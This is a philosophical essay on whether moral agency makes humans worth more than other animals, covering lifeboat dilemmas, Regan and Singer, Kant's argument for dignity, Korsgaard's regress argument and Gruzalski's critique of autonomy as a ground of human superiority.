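# Moral Agency, Human Value and the Comparison of Minds

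## What it means to say that one mind is worth more than another

Moral philosophers who compare minds ask whether some beings matter more than others, what makes the difference, and whether anyone could measure it. Most of the debate concerns humans and other animals, though some of it now extends to artificial systems. Many philosophers have held that humans are worth more because they can act morally or because they live in complex cultures. Others reply that pain matters equally whoever feels it. A charity may face these questions when it has to choose between spending the same money on people, hens or fish. *Comparisons of capacity for welfare and moral status across species*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, seeks a common basis for such choices and lists at least 33 orders of animals that humans exploit in large numbers.

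If a human and a dog were drowning and a boat had room for only one of them, nearly everyone would save the human. *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* reports two studies, with 622 participants in all, in which children and adults chose whom to save when varying numbers of humans and animals were in danger. Almost all the adults chose to save one human over even 100 dogs or pigs. Children aged five to nine had a weaker preference for saving humans, and many of them valued a dog's life as much as a human's.

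"Save the human" is a verdict about what to do, and at least four different beliefs could lie behind it:

- The human has higher moral status, and so counts for more than the dog even when the two have the same amount at stake.
- The human's life is better for the human than the dog's life is for the dog.
- The human has more future welfare to lose, perhaps forty good years against the dog's eight.
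- The human is worth more to other people, such as children or patients who depend on them.

Someone could accept any one of these and reject the rest. Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about their own results in *Large language models exhibit speciesist bias against animals*. They gave sinking-boat dilemmas to language models, which nearly always saved one human over as many as 100 animals. They warn that such a choice is not necessarily speciesist (discriminating on the basis of species alone), because the human's greater cognitive capacities, longer expected life or duties to dependants might each justify it.

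Experimenters can separate some of these explanations by holding one factor fixed. Jotautaitė and colleagues also used dilemmas in which either a human or a chimpanzee could receive treatment for a disease. The 296 American participants favoured the human even when the chimpanzee had the higher cognitive capacity, so they were not simply rewarding intelligence. All the language models tested chose the midpoint of the scale when the two had equal cognitive capacity. But two beings matched for intelligence may still differ in lifespan or in how many others rely on them, and a survey is evidence of what people prefer, which may not be what they ought to do.

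### Agents, patients and status

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and that others can hold responsible for what it does. A moral patient is a being to whom we owe something for its own sake. A healthy adult human is both. A newborn baby is a patient but not yet an agent. On the usual view, a dog is also a patient but not an agent. A coffee mug is neither, so damaging it may wrong its owner but can't wrong the mug.

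The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* distinguishes the beings who can recognise a moral claim from the beings who can suffer a moral wrong. It therefore rejects the argument some people make that, since only humans have duties, we have duties only to humans. Agents might still count for more than other moral patients, but anyone who thinks so needs a further argument.

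Moral status is how much, and in what way, a being counts morally for its own sake. Immanuel Kant thought that a man who shoots his worn-out dog violates no duty to the dog. He thought the act was wrong because cruelty to animals hardens people in their dealings with one another. This gives us a reason to spare the dog but gives the dog no moral status. The dog's value on this view is instrumental, meaning that it lies in what the dog's treatment leads to, whereas intrinsic value is the value something has in itself.

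The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* draws two cautions from cases of this kind. A reason to protect a being for the sake of others is not evidence of that being's status, and neither is the strength of a reason. It may be worse for a parent to kill their own child than a stranger's, but the extra wrong comes from the relationship, and the two children have the same status. The same could be true when a rescuer saves a human out of loyalty to fellow humans.

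Braus (2025), in *Moral status, suffering, and compassion*, does not accept this separation and proposes that a being's status should depend partly on its capacity for sentience and partly on how reliably it will reduce suffering overall. That would turn the fourth explanation of the rescue into a version of the first. This seems to me a serious problem, because a surgeon would apparently lose status on retiring, although what we owe the surgeon for the surgeon's own sake has not changed.

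Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Welfare is how well a life is going for the one who lives it, and philosophers disagree about what it consists in. Hedonists say it is the balance of pleasure over pain, and desire theorists say it is getting what one wants. Objective list theorists say it also includes goods such as knowledge, friendship and virtue. This disagreement affects how minds compare. If virtue is part of welfare, and only moral agents can be virtuous, then a fish lacks that part of welfare however pleasant its life is.

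Having a capacity also differs from using it. A sleeping adult isn't reasoning about anything but can still reason. The philosopher Peter Vallentyne, whom Rethink Priorities quote, separates both from potential: most adults could learn to play a simple piano piece, but only a few can play one now. The distinction between having and using a capacity applies to welfare too. A pig that spends her whole life in a gestation crate has a bad life, and part of the tragedy is that it could go much better. Her welfare range is the distance between the best and the worst welfare she can have at a time. It doesn't determine how well she fares, because an animal with a wide range might spend its life in a narrow part of it.

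If humans owe their value to the capacity for moral action, a cruel adult may have as much value as a kind one, but if they owe it to acting well, the cruel adult has less. Philosophers who hold what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a threshold conception of status think every being with a capacity that confers status has the same status, however often or well it uses that capacity. On a scalar conception, status depends partly on how well a being can use the capacity.

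### Four things to compare

"Worth more" can apply to a being, its life, its welfare at a moment, or what it produces. These rankings can differ, but they often agree when we compare a human with a dog, which makes it easy to confuse one with another.

Many people think killing a woman of 90 is as wrong as killing a woman of 20. The two women rank equally as beings, though the younger has a much more valuable future to lose. The older woman may have had a better life than any dog could have and still have less welfare ahead of her than a healthy puppy.

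Because lives differ in length, one animal can have higher welfare than another at every moment but lower welfare over its whole life. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a human enjoys 3 units of welfare a year for 80 years and a tortoise enjoys 2 units a year for 150. The human is better off in any given year, but the tortoise accumulates 300 units to the human's 240. Some philosophers would resist the conclusion that the tortoise has the better life. *Capacity for Welfare Across Species*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by Tatjana Višak, describes one common approach, judging welfare relative to lifespan. On this approach, a cat is not necessarily worse off than a human just because it dies younger.

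One being can be worth more than another in what it produces. An avalanche dog, for example, may save more people in one winter than the skier beside it will in a lifetime. If both were buried, a rescuer who cared only about consequences for other people would have a reason to pull out the dog first. Hardly anyone would conclude from this that the dog has higher status or a richer life.

### How a unitarian can still save the human

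Unitarianism is the view that equal interests count equally, whoever has them. The hierarchical view is that equal interests count for more in beings of higher moral status. Shelly Kagan, who proposed the name "unitarianism" and defends hierarchy, notes in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics* that both sides agree animals count.

A unitarian can favour the human over the dog in the boat case because the human has more at stake. Elizabeth Harman, a unitarian whom Rethink Priorities quote, compares the sudden, painless death of a person with that of a cat. Both lose future happiness, but the person also has plans that will fail, and loses the chance to come to terms with death and say goodbye. Because the person loses more by dying, a unitarian has a stronger reason to prevent the person's death, even without giving the person's interests extra weight.

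The rescue case therefore can't show which of the two views is right. A better test has equal stakes, such as a human and a dog in equally intense pain for equally long, with one dose of painkiller and no further effects. A unitarian has no reason based on status to prefer either patient, but a believer in hierarchy has a reason to treat the human. In another test, the dog has more to lose because it has ten good years left and the human has a day to live. A unitarian who looks only at what each will lose should save the dog.

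Tom Regan's theory of rights in *The Case for Animal Rights* faces the same problem. Regan held that humans and dogs have equal inherent value, but that if four humans and a dog were in a lifeboat and one had to go overboard, the humans could throw out the dog. Critics saw an inconsistency. Edwards, in *Tom Regan's Seafaring Dog and (Un)Equal Inherent Worth*, argues that Regan is right about the dog and should give up equal inherent worth. Daniel Kary tries to keep both by separating the value of the beings from the value of the experiences they could go on to have, but *Rejecting an Additive Solution to Regan's Lifeboat Case* (2024) disputes this solution. Regan's own defence was that death harms the dog less than it would harm a human. I think most unitarians would agree that this answers the charge of inconsistency, provided that the claim about harm is true.

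### Orders, ratios and numbers of beings

Suppose that death does harm the human more than a dog. We then know which loss is greater but not how much greater, and for many choices that matters. If the human stands to lose 10 units and each dog 9, two dogs together lose more than the human does. If each dog stands to lose 0.01, it takes more than a thousand dogs to outweigh the human. The human loses more than any one dog in both cases, so to weigh one human against some number of dogs, we need the ratio between their losses.

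Regan and the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer disagreed about this in The New York Review of Books in April 1985. Regan compared the harm to each individual with the harm to each other individual and never added harms together, so he only needed to rank them. On his view, it would not be wrong to throw a million dogs overboard to save the four humans, or a million humans to save one dog if death would harm each of those humans less than it would harm the dog.

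Singer replied by imagining a virus that kills both dogs and humans, where the only hope of a cure is an experiment that kills its subjects. Singer said Regan would have to prefer experimenting on a million dogs to experimenting on one human. A utilitarian adds up the harm to the dogs, and with enough dogs the total exceeds the harm to the human. Singer didn't say how many dogs that would take, and nobody can work out the number from a ranking alone.

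If harms do add up, the point is easy to write down. Let *L* be what each individual stands to lose and *s* the weight that a theory gives to its moral status. Saving *n* dogs is better than saving one human when

*n* > (*s*<sub>human</sub> / *s*<sub>dog</sub>) × (*L*<sub>human</sub> / *L*<sub>dog</sub>).

For a unitarian the first fraction is 1, so the switching point depends only on the difference in losses. Someone who would switch to the dogs at 50 might think that a human loses 50 times as much, or that a human loses ten times as much and counts for five times as much per unit lost. Both views give the same switching point, so we can't tell from the choice alone which one the person holds. The adults who saved one human over 100 dogs might have had a switching point above 100. Or they might have had none, because they refused to add up losses, as Regan did, or believed in something like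 Kant's dignity, a worth that no quantity of lesser goods can match.

A ratio requires a zero and a common unit. The zero is easy to find for losses, since losing nothing is zero for dogs and humans alike. It is much harder to find a unit of loss that means the same for both. Animal welfare scientists can measure whether a particular hen is doing better or worse than before. But Browning (2023) points out in *Welfare comparisons within and across species* that they have no established method for comparing those measures between individuals, even within one species. The data are compatible with several conclusions about who is better off.

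## Kant's argument from the capacity for morality to dignity

Immanuel Kant thought that no unit could measure the worth of a person. Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, which appeared in 1785, contains the best-known argument that humans have a special worth because they can act morally. Kant first looks for an end in itself, which is something nobody may treat merely as a means to something else, and then says what kind of worth it has. Scholars cite the passage as 4:428–436, after the volume and pages of the standard German edition. Its steps are roughly these:

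1. A categorical imperative is a command that binds every rational being, whatever that being happens to want. If there is such a command, something must have absolute worth, because a worth that depended on people's wants could only support commands to people who had those wants.
2. The things we want have only conditioned worth. If nobody had the wants and needs that make them attractive, they would be worth nothing.
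3. Beings without reason have only relative worth, as means. Kant calls them things.
4. Rational beings can't help regarding their own existence as an end in itself, and each does so on a ground that holds for all the others. So if anything is an end in itself, rational nature is.
5. In a "realm of ends", an ideal community of rational beings under laws they give themselves, everything has either a price or a dignity. Whatever has a price has an equivalent that could take its place. Whatever has a dignity has no equivalent.
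6. Prices depend on someone's inclinations, needs or tastes. Whatever makes a being an end in itself doesn't depend on these, and so has a dignity.
7. Morality is what makes a rational being an end in itself, because only through morality can it be a lawmaker in the realm of ends.
8. Therefore only morality, and humanity so far as it is capable of morality, has dignity.

Kant says that skill and hard work have a market price because they serve general human needs. Wit and a lively imagination have an affective price because people enjoy them without needing them. Keeping promises and helping others on principle have an inner worth, even when they achieve nothing. A bakery can replace one skilled baker with another, but Kant thinks nothing in nature or art could replace honesty.

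Kant applies the argument to "the human being, and in general every rational being", so "humanity" here isn't limited to our species. A rational alien would have dignity too, but it is harder to show that infants and some adults do. The argument is also conditional, as Bader points out in *The dignity of humanity*. At this stage Kant hasn't ruled out that morality is an illusion, and he leaves that task to the last part of the book. The argument therefore gives no reason yet to believe in dignity to someone who doubts that there are any categorical duties.

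Kant gives little support for his claim that beings without reason have only relative worth, which is the step in his argument that matters most for comparing humans with animals. He has argued that the things we want would be worthless if nobody wanted them, and a farmer may want a sheepdog. But the dog also has wants of its own. Even if the farmer lost interest in it and its price fell to nothing, a broken leg would hurt it just as much. Kant needs a reason to think that nobody else has to consider what matters to the dog, and the distinction between price and dignity doesn't supply one.

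### Which part of humanity has the worth

Elsewhere Kant separates humanity, the ability to set ends and organise how we pursue them, from personality, the ability to give oneself moral laws and answer for following them. Christine Korsgaard and Allen Wood, two leading Kantians, hold that humanity, in the sense of rational nature, is what we must treat as an end in itself. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard (2021) describes humanity as "our capacity to determine our ends through rational choice".

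This leaves some doubt about whether moral agency gives people their worth. A man might be able to plan a career and run a company but be unable to grasp a moral reason. He has dignity if the ability to set ends is enough, but not if dignity also requires the ability to act morally. Korsgaard would probably reply that no one has one ability without the other, because a being that can step back from its desires and ask whether they are good reasons can already act on principles, and its principles make its actions morally good or bad.

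Richard Dean instead identifies humanity with the good will, the disposition to put duty before self-love. According to Bader, this reading is tempting because Kant held both that only the good will is good without condition and that humanity has absolute worth. If absolute worth is a kind of unconditional goodness, both claims can be true only if humanity and the good will are the same thing.

Suppose a man has cheated and exploited people all his life and never cared about doing right. If dignity comes from the power to set ends, he has as much of it as anyone, and a surgeon may not kill him for his organs to save five honest patients. If dignity comes from the good will, he could have been an end in itself but isn't one. The second view may be less harsh than it sounds, since a good will doesn't require a spotless record and fewer people may lack one than we fear. As Korsgaard notes, Kant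 also thought we can never be certain of anyone's fundamental disposition, so we may not treat people who seem to have bad characters as mere means.

But then the man is protected only because we don't know whether he has a good will. If he lacks one, the surgeon who kills him has taken a terrible moral risk but hasn't wronged an end in itself. Most people would say that the surgeon has wronged him. Bader adds a simpler objection, that all rational beings have humanity but not all have a good will, so the two can't be identical.

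Oliver Sensen doubts that dignity is a value that could ground duties. He reads it as an elevated rank. A person with dignity stands above the rest of nature, much as a duke stands above commoners. On this reading, our duties to her come from the categorical imperative, which commands us to respect her whatever her rank. Bader quotes Sensen's remark that dignity is not "itself a concept that carries any justificatory weight". The lifelong wrongdoer therefore loses no protection, because his rank never provided any. But if Sensen is right, human dignity cannot explain why we owe more to humans than to dogs. The explanation would have to come from the categorical imperative and whom it commands us to respect.

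Bader agrees that dignity isn't a value but gives it a larger role. He thinks values belong to states of affairs we should bring about, such as someone's being happy. A person already exists, and we should respect her rather than bring her about. On his account, having humanity puts a being in the group for whom our principles of action must be able to hold as universal laws. The wrongdoer is in this group because he has humanity, whatever he does with it. A dog is not in the group, so we need some reason to think that our principles don't have to take account of beings who can't adopt principles themselves.

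### From the value of ends to the value of whoever sets them

In 1986 Korsgaard argued that rational beings must regard themselves as ends in themselves. Other philosophers call this the regress argument, because it goes back from the things we value to the condition of their value. Suppose a woman spends every evening learning the cello. As a rational being, she can't decide to do so unless she thinks it is good. But playing the cello isn't good in itself, and her wanting to play doesn't make it good. According to Korsgaard, she must be attributing to herself the power to confer value on her ends by rationally choosing them. That means she attributes a fundamental value to herself, since all other value depends on this power of choice, which depends on nothing further. Other people have the same power, so she must value it in them too.

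Readers doubted the last two steps. A judge can award a prize without deserving one, so perhaps a being can give things value without having any itself. Even if the cellist must value her own power of choice, it isn't clear why she must value anyone else's.

Korsgaard has since answered both objections. She now says that to value people is to treat their interests and choices as mattering, so the cellist already values herself when she treats playing as worth her evenings simply because it matters to her. To explain why the cellist must also value others, Korsgaard distinguishes a valuable property from a normative standing, which is something like an authority to make claims. A woman can prize her own intelligence without caring about anyone else's. But if she says that she may vote because she is a citizen, she can't consistently deny the vote to other citizens. Korsgaard thinks that our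 humanity gives us such a standing. She compares forcing someone to taking away her vote, and deceiving someone to tampering with her ballot.

This seems a good reason to extend the standing to every rational being if any of them has it, but a weaker reason to think that any of them does. The cellist could say only that she likes playing, without claiming an authority that others must respect. Erkan (2025), in *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value*, describes a related objection by Paul Guyer, who argues that we can't derive an objective value from a commitment. Even if acting at all commits the cellist to valuing her own agency, she can ask why she should care about being an agent, and any answer seems to rely on a value that no one conferred. Andrea Sangiovanni similarly objects that Korsgaard assumes rationality is valuable. Erkan thinks a modified version of her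 view can survive these objections.

It is also doubtful that Kant argued this way. Timmermann (2006), in *Value without regress*, denies that there is any regress at 4:428. He finds only a survey of candidates for an objective end, and he thinks Kant was wise not to base a person's special standing on conferring value. Bader adds that a regress of this kind would end elsewhere, either in happiness, if we look for the source of useful things' value, or in the good will, if we look for the condition on which all other goods depend.

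Donald Regan (not the Tom Regan of the lifeboat) raised another objection in 2002, arguing that choosing can't confer value unless something is already worth choosing. The cellist might have wondered whether to learn the cello or spend her evenings counting bathroom tiles. If the cello was better, she recognised its value rather than creating it. If neither was better, she had no basis for choosing and could have tossed a coin. A power to make arbitrary choices doesn't seem to deserve much reverence. *The Value of Humanity* raises a parallel difficulty about laws, since it is unclear on what basis the will could rationally give itself a law unless some principle already binds it.

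A Kantian can reply that choices aren't arbitrary, because they must be consistent with the categorical imperative. This requirement rules out robbing a music shop, but it doesn't favour the cello over the tiles. Hills (2005), in *Rational Nature as the Source of Value*, defends the idea that other values come from rational nature, though she admits it isn't obvious what it is to be a source of value.

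A better reply is that some things are good for the cellist before she chooses anything, such as pleasure, company and freedom from pain. Korsgaard allows for this when she says that we usually choose what is good from our own point of view, and that in doing so we treat what is good for us as good absolutely. But other animals also have a good of their own, and Korsgaard concludes that they too are ends in themselves. She later linked this position to the view that anything important must be important to someone. So the reply that best protects her argument from Donald Regan's objection also prevents it from showing that humans have a worth that other animals lack.

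### Owing duties and being owed them

Many people who have never read Kant accept a shorter argument, that we owe more to humans than to other animals because only humans have duties. Its conclusion is weaker than the claim that we have duties only to humans, but it lacks the same premise, that what we owe to a being depends on what that being can owe. For example, the fact that a lion owes nothing to an antelope doesn't settle what we may do to the lion.

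Tom Regan rejected this premise because he thought moral consideration depends on what humans share with many animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his description of beings who want and remember things, suffer, and have lives that go well or badly for them. Steve Sapontzis argued in 1987 that moral respect should extend to animals because they can suffer, whether or not they can reason. On both views, moral agency explains why humans, unlike lions, must think about whom they hurt, but not why an agent's pain should count for more.

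Moral agency creates some additional duties. We can lie to a human, break a promise to her or ignore her refusal of consent, and it is hard to see how anyone could do these things to a hen. We therefore have more kinds of duty to the human, but this doesn't show that her broken leg matters more than an equally painful injury to the hen. Agency can also reduce what we owe someone, since a burglar may deserve prison in a way that a dog that steals food doesn't.

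Linville (2000), in *A Defense of Human Dignity*, tries to supply the missing premise. He distinguishes properties that make something a good member of its kind from "great-making" properties, which make a thing worth more than things that lack them. Speed may make a falcon a better falcon without making it worth more than a tortoise. Linville thinks moral agency is great-making. Paul Taylor, an environmental philosopher, had objected that humans can't be morally superior to animals, because only moral agents can be morally better or worse than one another. Linville agrees that it makes no sense to call a human more virtuous than a penguin, but replies that he is comparing the worth of beings with and without moral capacities.

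To show that moral agency raises worth, Linville imagines God choosing between a world where creation stops after the plants and one with everything in the first chapter of Genesis, including moral agents. He thinks the second world is more worthy of God's choice because moral goodness is impossible without agents. But that world also contains fish, birds and cattle, so sentient life might account for the difference. A fairer test would add moral agents to a world that already had animals, and the agents would bring cruelty as well as kindness. Even if they made the world better, it wouldn't follow that we owed them more than we owed the animals. Great music may also make a world better, but we don't think a violinist's toothache matters more than a plumber's.

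Another argument for the superiority of moral agents is that if moral reasons exist independently of us and only humans can perceive them, animals may be missing something important. Korsgaard points out that even philosophers who believe in such reasons needn't accept this. Thomas Nagel, who believes in them, says that if cockroaches can't think about what they should do, "there is nothing they should do". A cockroach therefore isn't missing any moral reasons that apply to it. Korsgaard compares the value of being moral to the value a man places on being a father. He may think it extremely important to be a good father without thinking less of men who have no children.

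Contractualists have a more promising reply. They hold that moral rules are the ones people can justify to one another. In T. M. Scanlon's version, as Korsgaard describes it, we have moral reasons because we have reason to want to live in mutual respect with others, which requires being able to justify ourselves to them. Animals neither offer justifications nor ask for them. A contractualist could conclude that moral obligations exist only within a mutual relationship that animals can't enter. Kant's political philosophy contains a similar idea. In a passage Erkan quotes, Kant describes innate equality as a condition in which others can't bind us to more than we can bind them to in return. If a dog had claims on us, it would bind us, but we couldn't bind it in return.

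Reciprocity explains well who can make and follow rules, but it doesn't establish whom the rules should protect. A two-year-old can't vote or obey the law, yet the law still protects her. Even for Kant, a being can have moral standing without having duties, since duty doesn't apply to the supreme head of the realm of ends.

A narrower argument, from fairness, is that people who restrain themselves for our sake deserve the same restraint from us. But that would favour those who have actually cooperated. We might owe more to a guide dog after ten years of work than to a swindler who has never kept a bargain, even though only the swindler is a moral agent.

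Some Kantians agree that reason has special worth but reject Kant's conclusion about animals. Wood uses "logocentrism" for the idea that only rational nature has absolute and unconditional value. Garthoff, in *Meriting Concern and Meriting Respect*, discusses this idea and "the ghastly inference" that people draw from it. Kant drew an inference of this kind when he wrote that we may dispose of irrational animals as we please. Wood accepts logocentrism but argues that we can owe direct consideration to beings that have only part of a rational nature. *A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Duties to Animals* (2014) argues that Kantian ethics can't protect what is vulnerable in human beings unless it also protects sentient animals.

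### Why dignity gives no exchange rate

If two things both have a price, we can ask how much of one would replace the other. Kant denies that we can ask this about a person, because a person's dignity is "infinitely far above all price" and cannot be calculated against it or compared with it. On his view, there is therefore no ratio, not even a very large one, between the moral status of a human and that of a dog that could tell us how many dogs outweigh one human.

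Representing dignity as a number by giving each human infinite value has implausible consequences. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving a human life would outweigh certain relief for any number of suffering dogs, because a billionth of infinity is still infinite. Saving two people would also be no better than saving one, because twice infinity is no more than infinity.

We could avoid this second result by saying that any dignity outranks every price and that two dignities outrank one. But Bader argues that if dignity is a value, nothing prevents us from trading one person's dignity for that of others. Suppose that two murderers will each kill a stranger unless a bystander kills a third stranger. If the bystander should minimise violations of dignity, he should kill. Bader quotes Robert Nozick's observation that if Kant had held this view, he would have told us to minimise the use of humanity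 simply as a means. Kant instead wrote that each of us must never use humanity merely as a means, which forbids the bystander to kill one person to save two. In *Fellow Creatures*, Korsgaard contrasts this with utilitarianism, which in principle allows us to use a human being as a mere means.

A rule against using people doesn't settle whom to help when we aren't using anyone. If a rescuer has room in the boat for either a human or a dog, the rescuer doesn't use the one left to drown as a means to anything. Kant would tell the rescuer to save the human, because he classes the dog as a thing. He doesn't need to compare what each would lose, and his answer would be the same for one dog or a million. If we think Kant was wrong to class dogs as things, we still can't use dignity to compare a human's mild headache with a dog's agony. A charity dividing its money between people and hens may not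 use the people merely as means, but it would still have to decide how much relief for hens is worth as much as relief for one person.

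## Whether the ability to be moral makes a life better

Moral agency might make a human's life better for the human, even if we can't use dignity to work out how much a human counts compared with a dog. If so, a human who dies loses something that no dog has. Even a unitarian could accept this, since it gives neither the human nor the dog a higher status.

In her 1986 article *Self-Interest and Interest in Selves*, Susan Wolf connected the special value of persons to the fact that they live, or could live, "richer lives than other beings". Persons can pursue many different ideals, show and appreciate moral virtue, and commit themselves to moral laws. A nurse who stays after her shift to sit with a frightened patient does something good that a goat could not do, and on this view her own life is richer for it.

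R. G. Frey, a utilitarian, gave a different reason, based on comparing the quality of human and animal lives. *The Moral Irrelevance of Autonomy* explains that he found moral rights too fuzzy a line between humans and other animals. In 1987 he wrote that we can shape our lives to fit a conception of the good life we have chosen, and that living it out brings a sense of achievement and "considerable satisfaction". A woman who wanted to be a good teacher can enjoy a lesson that goes well, and also enjoy having become the teacher she set out to be. A dog can enjoy a walk, but presumably it never has the second kind of enjoyment.

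Wolf's reason depends on morality in a way that Frey's doesn't. An ambitious burglar could take great satisfaction in living out his conception of the good life. Frey's argument supports the value of moral agency only because moral agents can also judge and shape their lives.

Gruzalski, in *Autonomy and the Orthodoxy of Human Superiority* (1996), argues against both. By autonomy he means more than the ability to choose, since goats and chickens make choices too. He contrasts a man who merely cooks with one who thinks of himself as a cook and wants to become a better one. The second man has a standard and tries to live up to it. For autonomy in this sense to make our lives more valuable than other animals' lives, Gruzalski says, two claims must be true:

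1. Autonomy adds positive value to a life.
2. A life with this added value is typically more valuable than any life without autonomy.

The second claim is necessary because an animal without autonomy might have some other ability, such as flight, that adds just as much.

Both of Gruzalski's claims are about the value of lives, whereas Wolf was explaining the value of persons. Aaltola (2010), in *Three standard arguments against the individual value of non-human animals*, reports Paola Cavalieri's objection to inferring the second from the first. Rationality may be valuable without making whoever has it more valuable, just as artistic talent doesn't make a violinist count for more than a plumber. So even if both claims are true, they show at most that a human has more to lose by dying.

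### The holy will

Gruzalski argues that a being can lack the ability to be moral and still be superior to one that has it, though it seems natural to think that this ability makes a being better. The argument uses Kant's idea of a holy will, which Kant attributes to God. The word "ought" is out of place for such a will because whatever it wants already agrees with the moral law. Gruzalski concludes that God, who can't act wrongly, lacks the ability to be moral or immoral. Yet Kant ranks God's will above ours, which often goes wrong.

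"Ought" doesn't apply to an armadillo either. Gruzalski infers that an armadillo's inability to make moral choices doesn't show that its life is worth less than ours. He quotes a poem by Denise Levertov in which no animal falters and each knows what it must do. He suggests that our habit of stopping to ask what we should do may even make us inferior.

This argument refutes the claim that every being with the ability to be moral outranks every being without it, but it doesn't show that the ability adds nothing. A woman with no sense of smell may have a better life than a man with a keen one, and his sense of smell may still make his life better than it would be without it. Likewise, God might be superior to us for other reasons.

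Saying that God lacks the ability to be moral is also misleading. A holy will understands the moral law and wills what it requires. It lacks only the ability to do otherwise. An honest shopkeeper may be incapable of cheating a blind customer, but we would hardly say that this makes her less able to be moral. Bresolin, in *Kant's Concept of the Holy Will*, treats the holy will as a model for human beings. We come closer to it by understanding our duties better and wanting more wholeheartedly to do them. If we lost our grasp of moral reasons, we would be as free of hesitation as the armadillo, but further from the holy will.

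Still, if the best will can't do wrong, moral agency probably doesn't get its value from the freedom to do wrong. Someone who agrees with Wolf should say instead that its value comes from understanding good reasons and acting on them. That value would then depend on what the agent does.

Gruzalski returned to the subject in *The Ability To Be Moral Fails To Show That Humans are More Valuable* (2004). He dismisses thinking, rationality and self-consciousness as grounds for greater human worth, and singles out the ability to be moral as the one ground that seems immune to the usual criticisms.

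### Satisfaction and frustration

Frey's argument depends on how people feel, so it could be true of some people and false of others. Gruzalski points out that Frey writes as though we succeed in living out our conception of the good life, when we can only try. A goat can't feel that it has failed as a goat, but someone who wanted to be a concert pianist and instead teaches reluctant children may feel every working day that she has failed.

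Getting what we want also brings difficulties. People who have gained good health, a home or a reputation want to keep it, and eventually they lose it, at death if not before. Other pleasures, such as a concert or a kiss, soon end. We want to repeat them, and our higher expectations make the next one more likely to disappoint. Gruzalski adds that some of our most important desires, such as the desire that the people we love won't die, are certain to be frustrated.

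He also thinks shaping a life distracts us from it. A hiker thinking about the view from the top notices fewer of the flowers beside the path. And anyone with a standard can find that things fall short of it. Gruzalski quotes the environmentalist Dave Foreman, who described meeting a jaguar on a river in Belize as the joy of his life and said that rationality and abstraction had ceased. Gruzalski suggests that the experience would have been worse if Foreman had been wondering whether the jaguar would make a good photograph.

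These drawbacks are real, but Gruzalski doesn't weigh them against the benefits. He says it is plausible that the dissatisfaction of thwarted desires outweighs the value of satisfied ones, and he supports this with examples and with the Buddha's teaching that attachment to desire and aversion causes suffering. Someone else could collect examples of people who are glad of the lives they have made. Autonomy also prevents some suffering, as when a man gives up drinking because he doesn't like what he is becoming. And animals get frustrated too, even without a conception of the good life. A hen may be frustrated all day because she can't leave her cage.

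Some of Gruzalski's examples even support Frey. Foreman, who founded Earth First!, presumably spent time in wild places partly because he had decided that they mattered. A Buddhist who trains for years to stop judging everything is shaping her life by a conception of how to live. In one of Gruzalski's stories, a monk named Tanzan carries a young woman across a muddy road. His companion Ekido broods until nightfall, then objects that monks are supposed to keep away from women. Tanzan replies that he left her at the road and asks whether Ekido is still carrying her. Gruzalski uses the story to show how judging spoils experience. It is a good argument against brooding, but Tanzan is as much a moral agent as Ekido, since he saw that the woman needed help and judged that helping her mattered more than the rule.

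In *Response*, printed directly after Gruzalski's paper in the same journal, Frey (1996) called it odd to be counted among those who believe in human superiority. He thought that the value of a life depends on its quality, and that some human lives are of such low quality that the lives of some healthy animals are worth more. He held the same view in *Moral community and animal research in medicine* (1997), where he wrote that the quality of a life depends on its richness.

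This corrects a misunderstanding, since Frey wasn't ranking species. But his argument still requires that autonomy make a normal human life better than it would otherwise be, and making it richer may not be enough. Guilt, envy, shame and the dread of death all make a life richer if richness means variety of experience, but a varied life can be miserable. If richness instead means a variety of good things, we need to know whether the good things outweigh the bad, and Gruzalski doubts that they do.

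Gruzalski subtitled his *Reply* (1996) "The Instrumental Value of Autonomy", and Frey's appeal to satisfaction can give autonomy only that kind of value. Nelson (1992), in *Response to Comstock*, makes a similar point about John Stuart Mill and other utilitarians. If happiness is the only thing good in itself, autonomy matters only so far as respecting it makes people happier. On that view, autonomy would have been a misfortune for a person whose ambitions made her miserable.

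### The goods that other animals have

Even if autonomy makes our lives better, we would still need to show that it adds more than anything an animal has and we lack. Gruzalski's example is the Canada goose, which can fly, ride air currents, read the weather and migrate hundreds of miles a year. People can't do these things unaided. We can keep promises, which geese can't, but Gruzalski thinks that declaring our abilities superior begs the question.

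Louis Lombardi argued that a being with a greater range of capacities has more inherent worth, and that humans have a greater range than animals or plants. Paul Taylor accepted that humans have capacities that other species lack but asked why this should give them greater worth. Anderson (1993), in *Species Equality and the Foundations of Moral Theory*, describes this exchange and adds that different capacities have different goods. The good of the capacity for desire is satisfaction, and the good of the capacity for nutrition is being well fed. Anderson thinks that if we count each as one unit of the same thing called worth, we hide the comparison we were supposed to make.

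Counting capacities also ignores how each can be frustrated. Donald VanDeVeer thought that giving more weight to beings with higher psychological capacities would produce a greater balance of pleasure over pain. Anderson replies that this begs the question, since beings with those capacities will suffer if they can't have the satisfactions that go with them. A goose, for example, doesn't suffer from lacking a university education. A new capacity makes both satisfaction and deprivation possible, and the gain depends on which happens more.

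Gruzalski's own comparison is no better supported. He says that nothing in our thinking begins to show that birds aren't happy, and mentions their singing, play and care for their young. But birdsong isn't good evidence of bliss, and a wild goose may also be hungry, cold or injured. He shows that his opponents haven't proved their second claim, but leaves open whether a good human life is better than a good goose's life.

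### The capacity for evil

Gruzalski begins his discussion of the first claim by listing things people have done while trying to live out their conceptions of the good life, including genocide, rape, murder, nuclear bombs and the destruction of rainforests. He then sets the list aside because these are mostly harms to others, and he wants to know what a life is worth to the person living it.

That may be fair to Frey, who appeals to felt satisfaction, but it is too generous to Wolf. If the nurse's life is richer because she helped someone else, a torturer's life should be poorer because he hurt someone else, since we can't count effects on other people only when the conduct is good.

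Suppose, with invented numbers, that each kind act adds 1 unit to the value of the agent's life and each cruel act subtracts 3. Three people each perform 40 kind or cruel acts, and a dog, which is not a moral agent, performs none.

| | Kind acts | Cruel acts | Value from conduct | Value if the capacity itself adds 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 36 | 4 | +24 | +74 |
| Second person | 30 | 10 | 0 | +50 |
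| Third person | 10 | 30 | −80 | −30 |
| Dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

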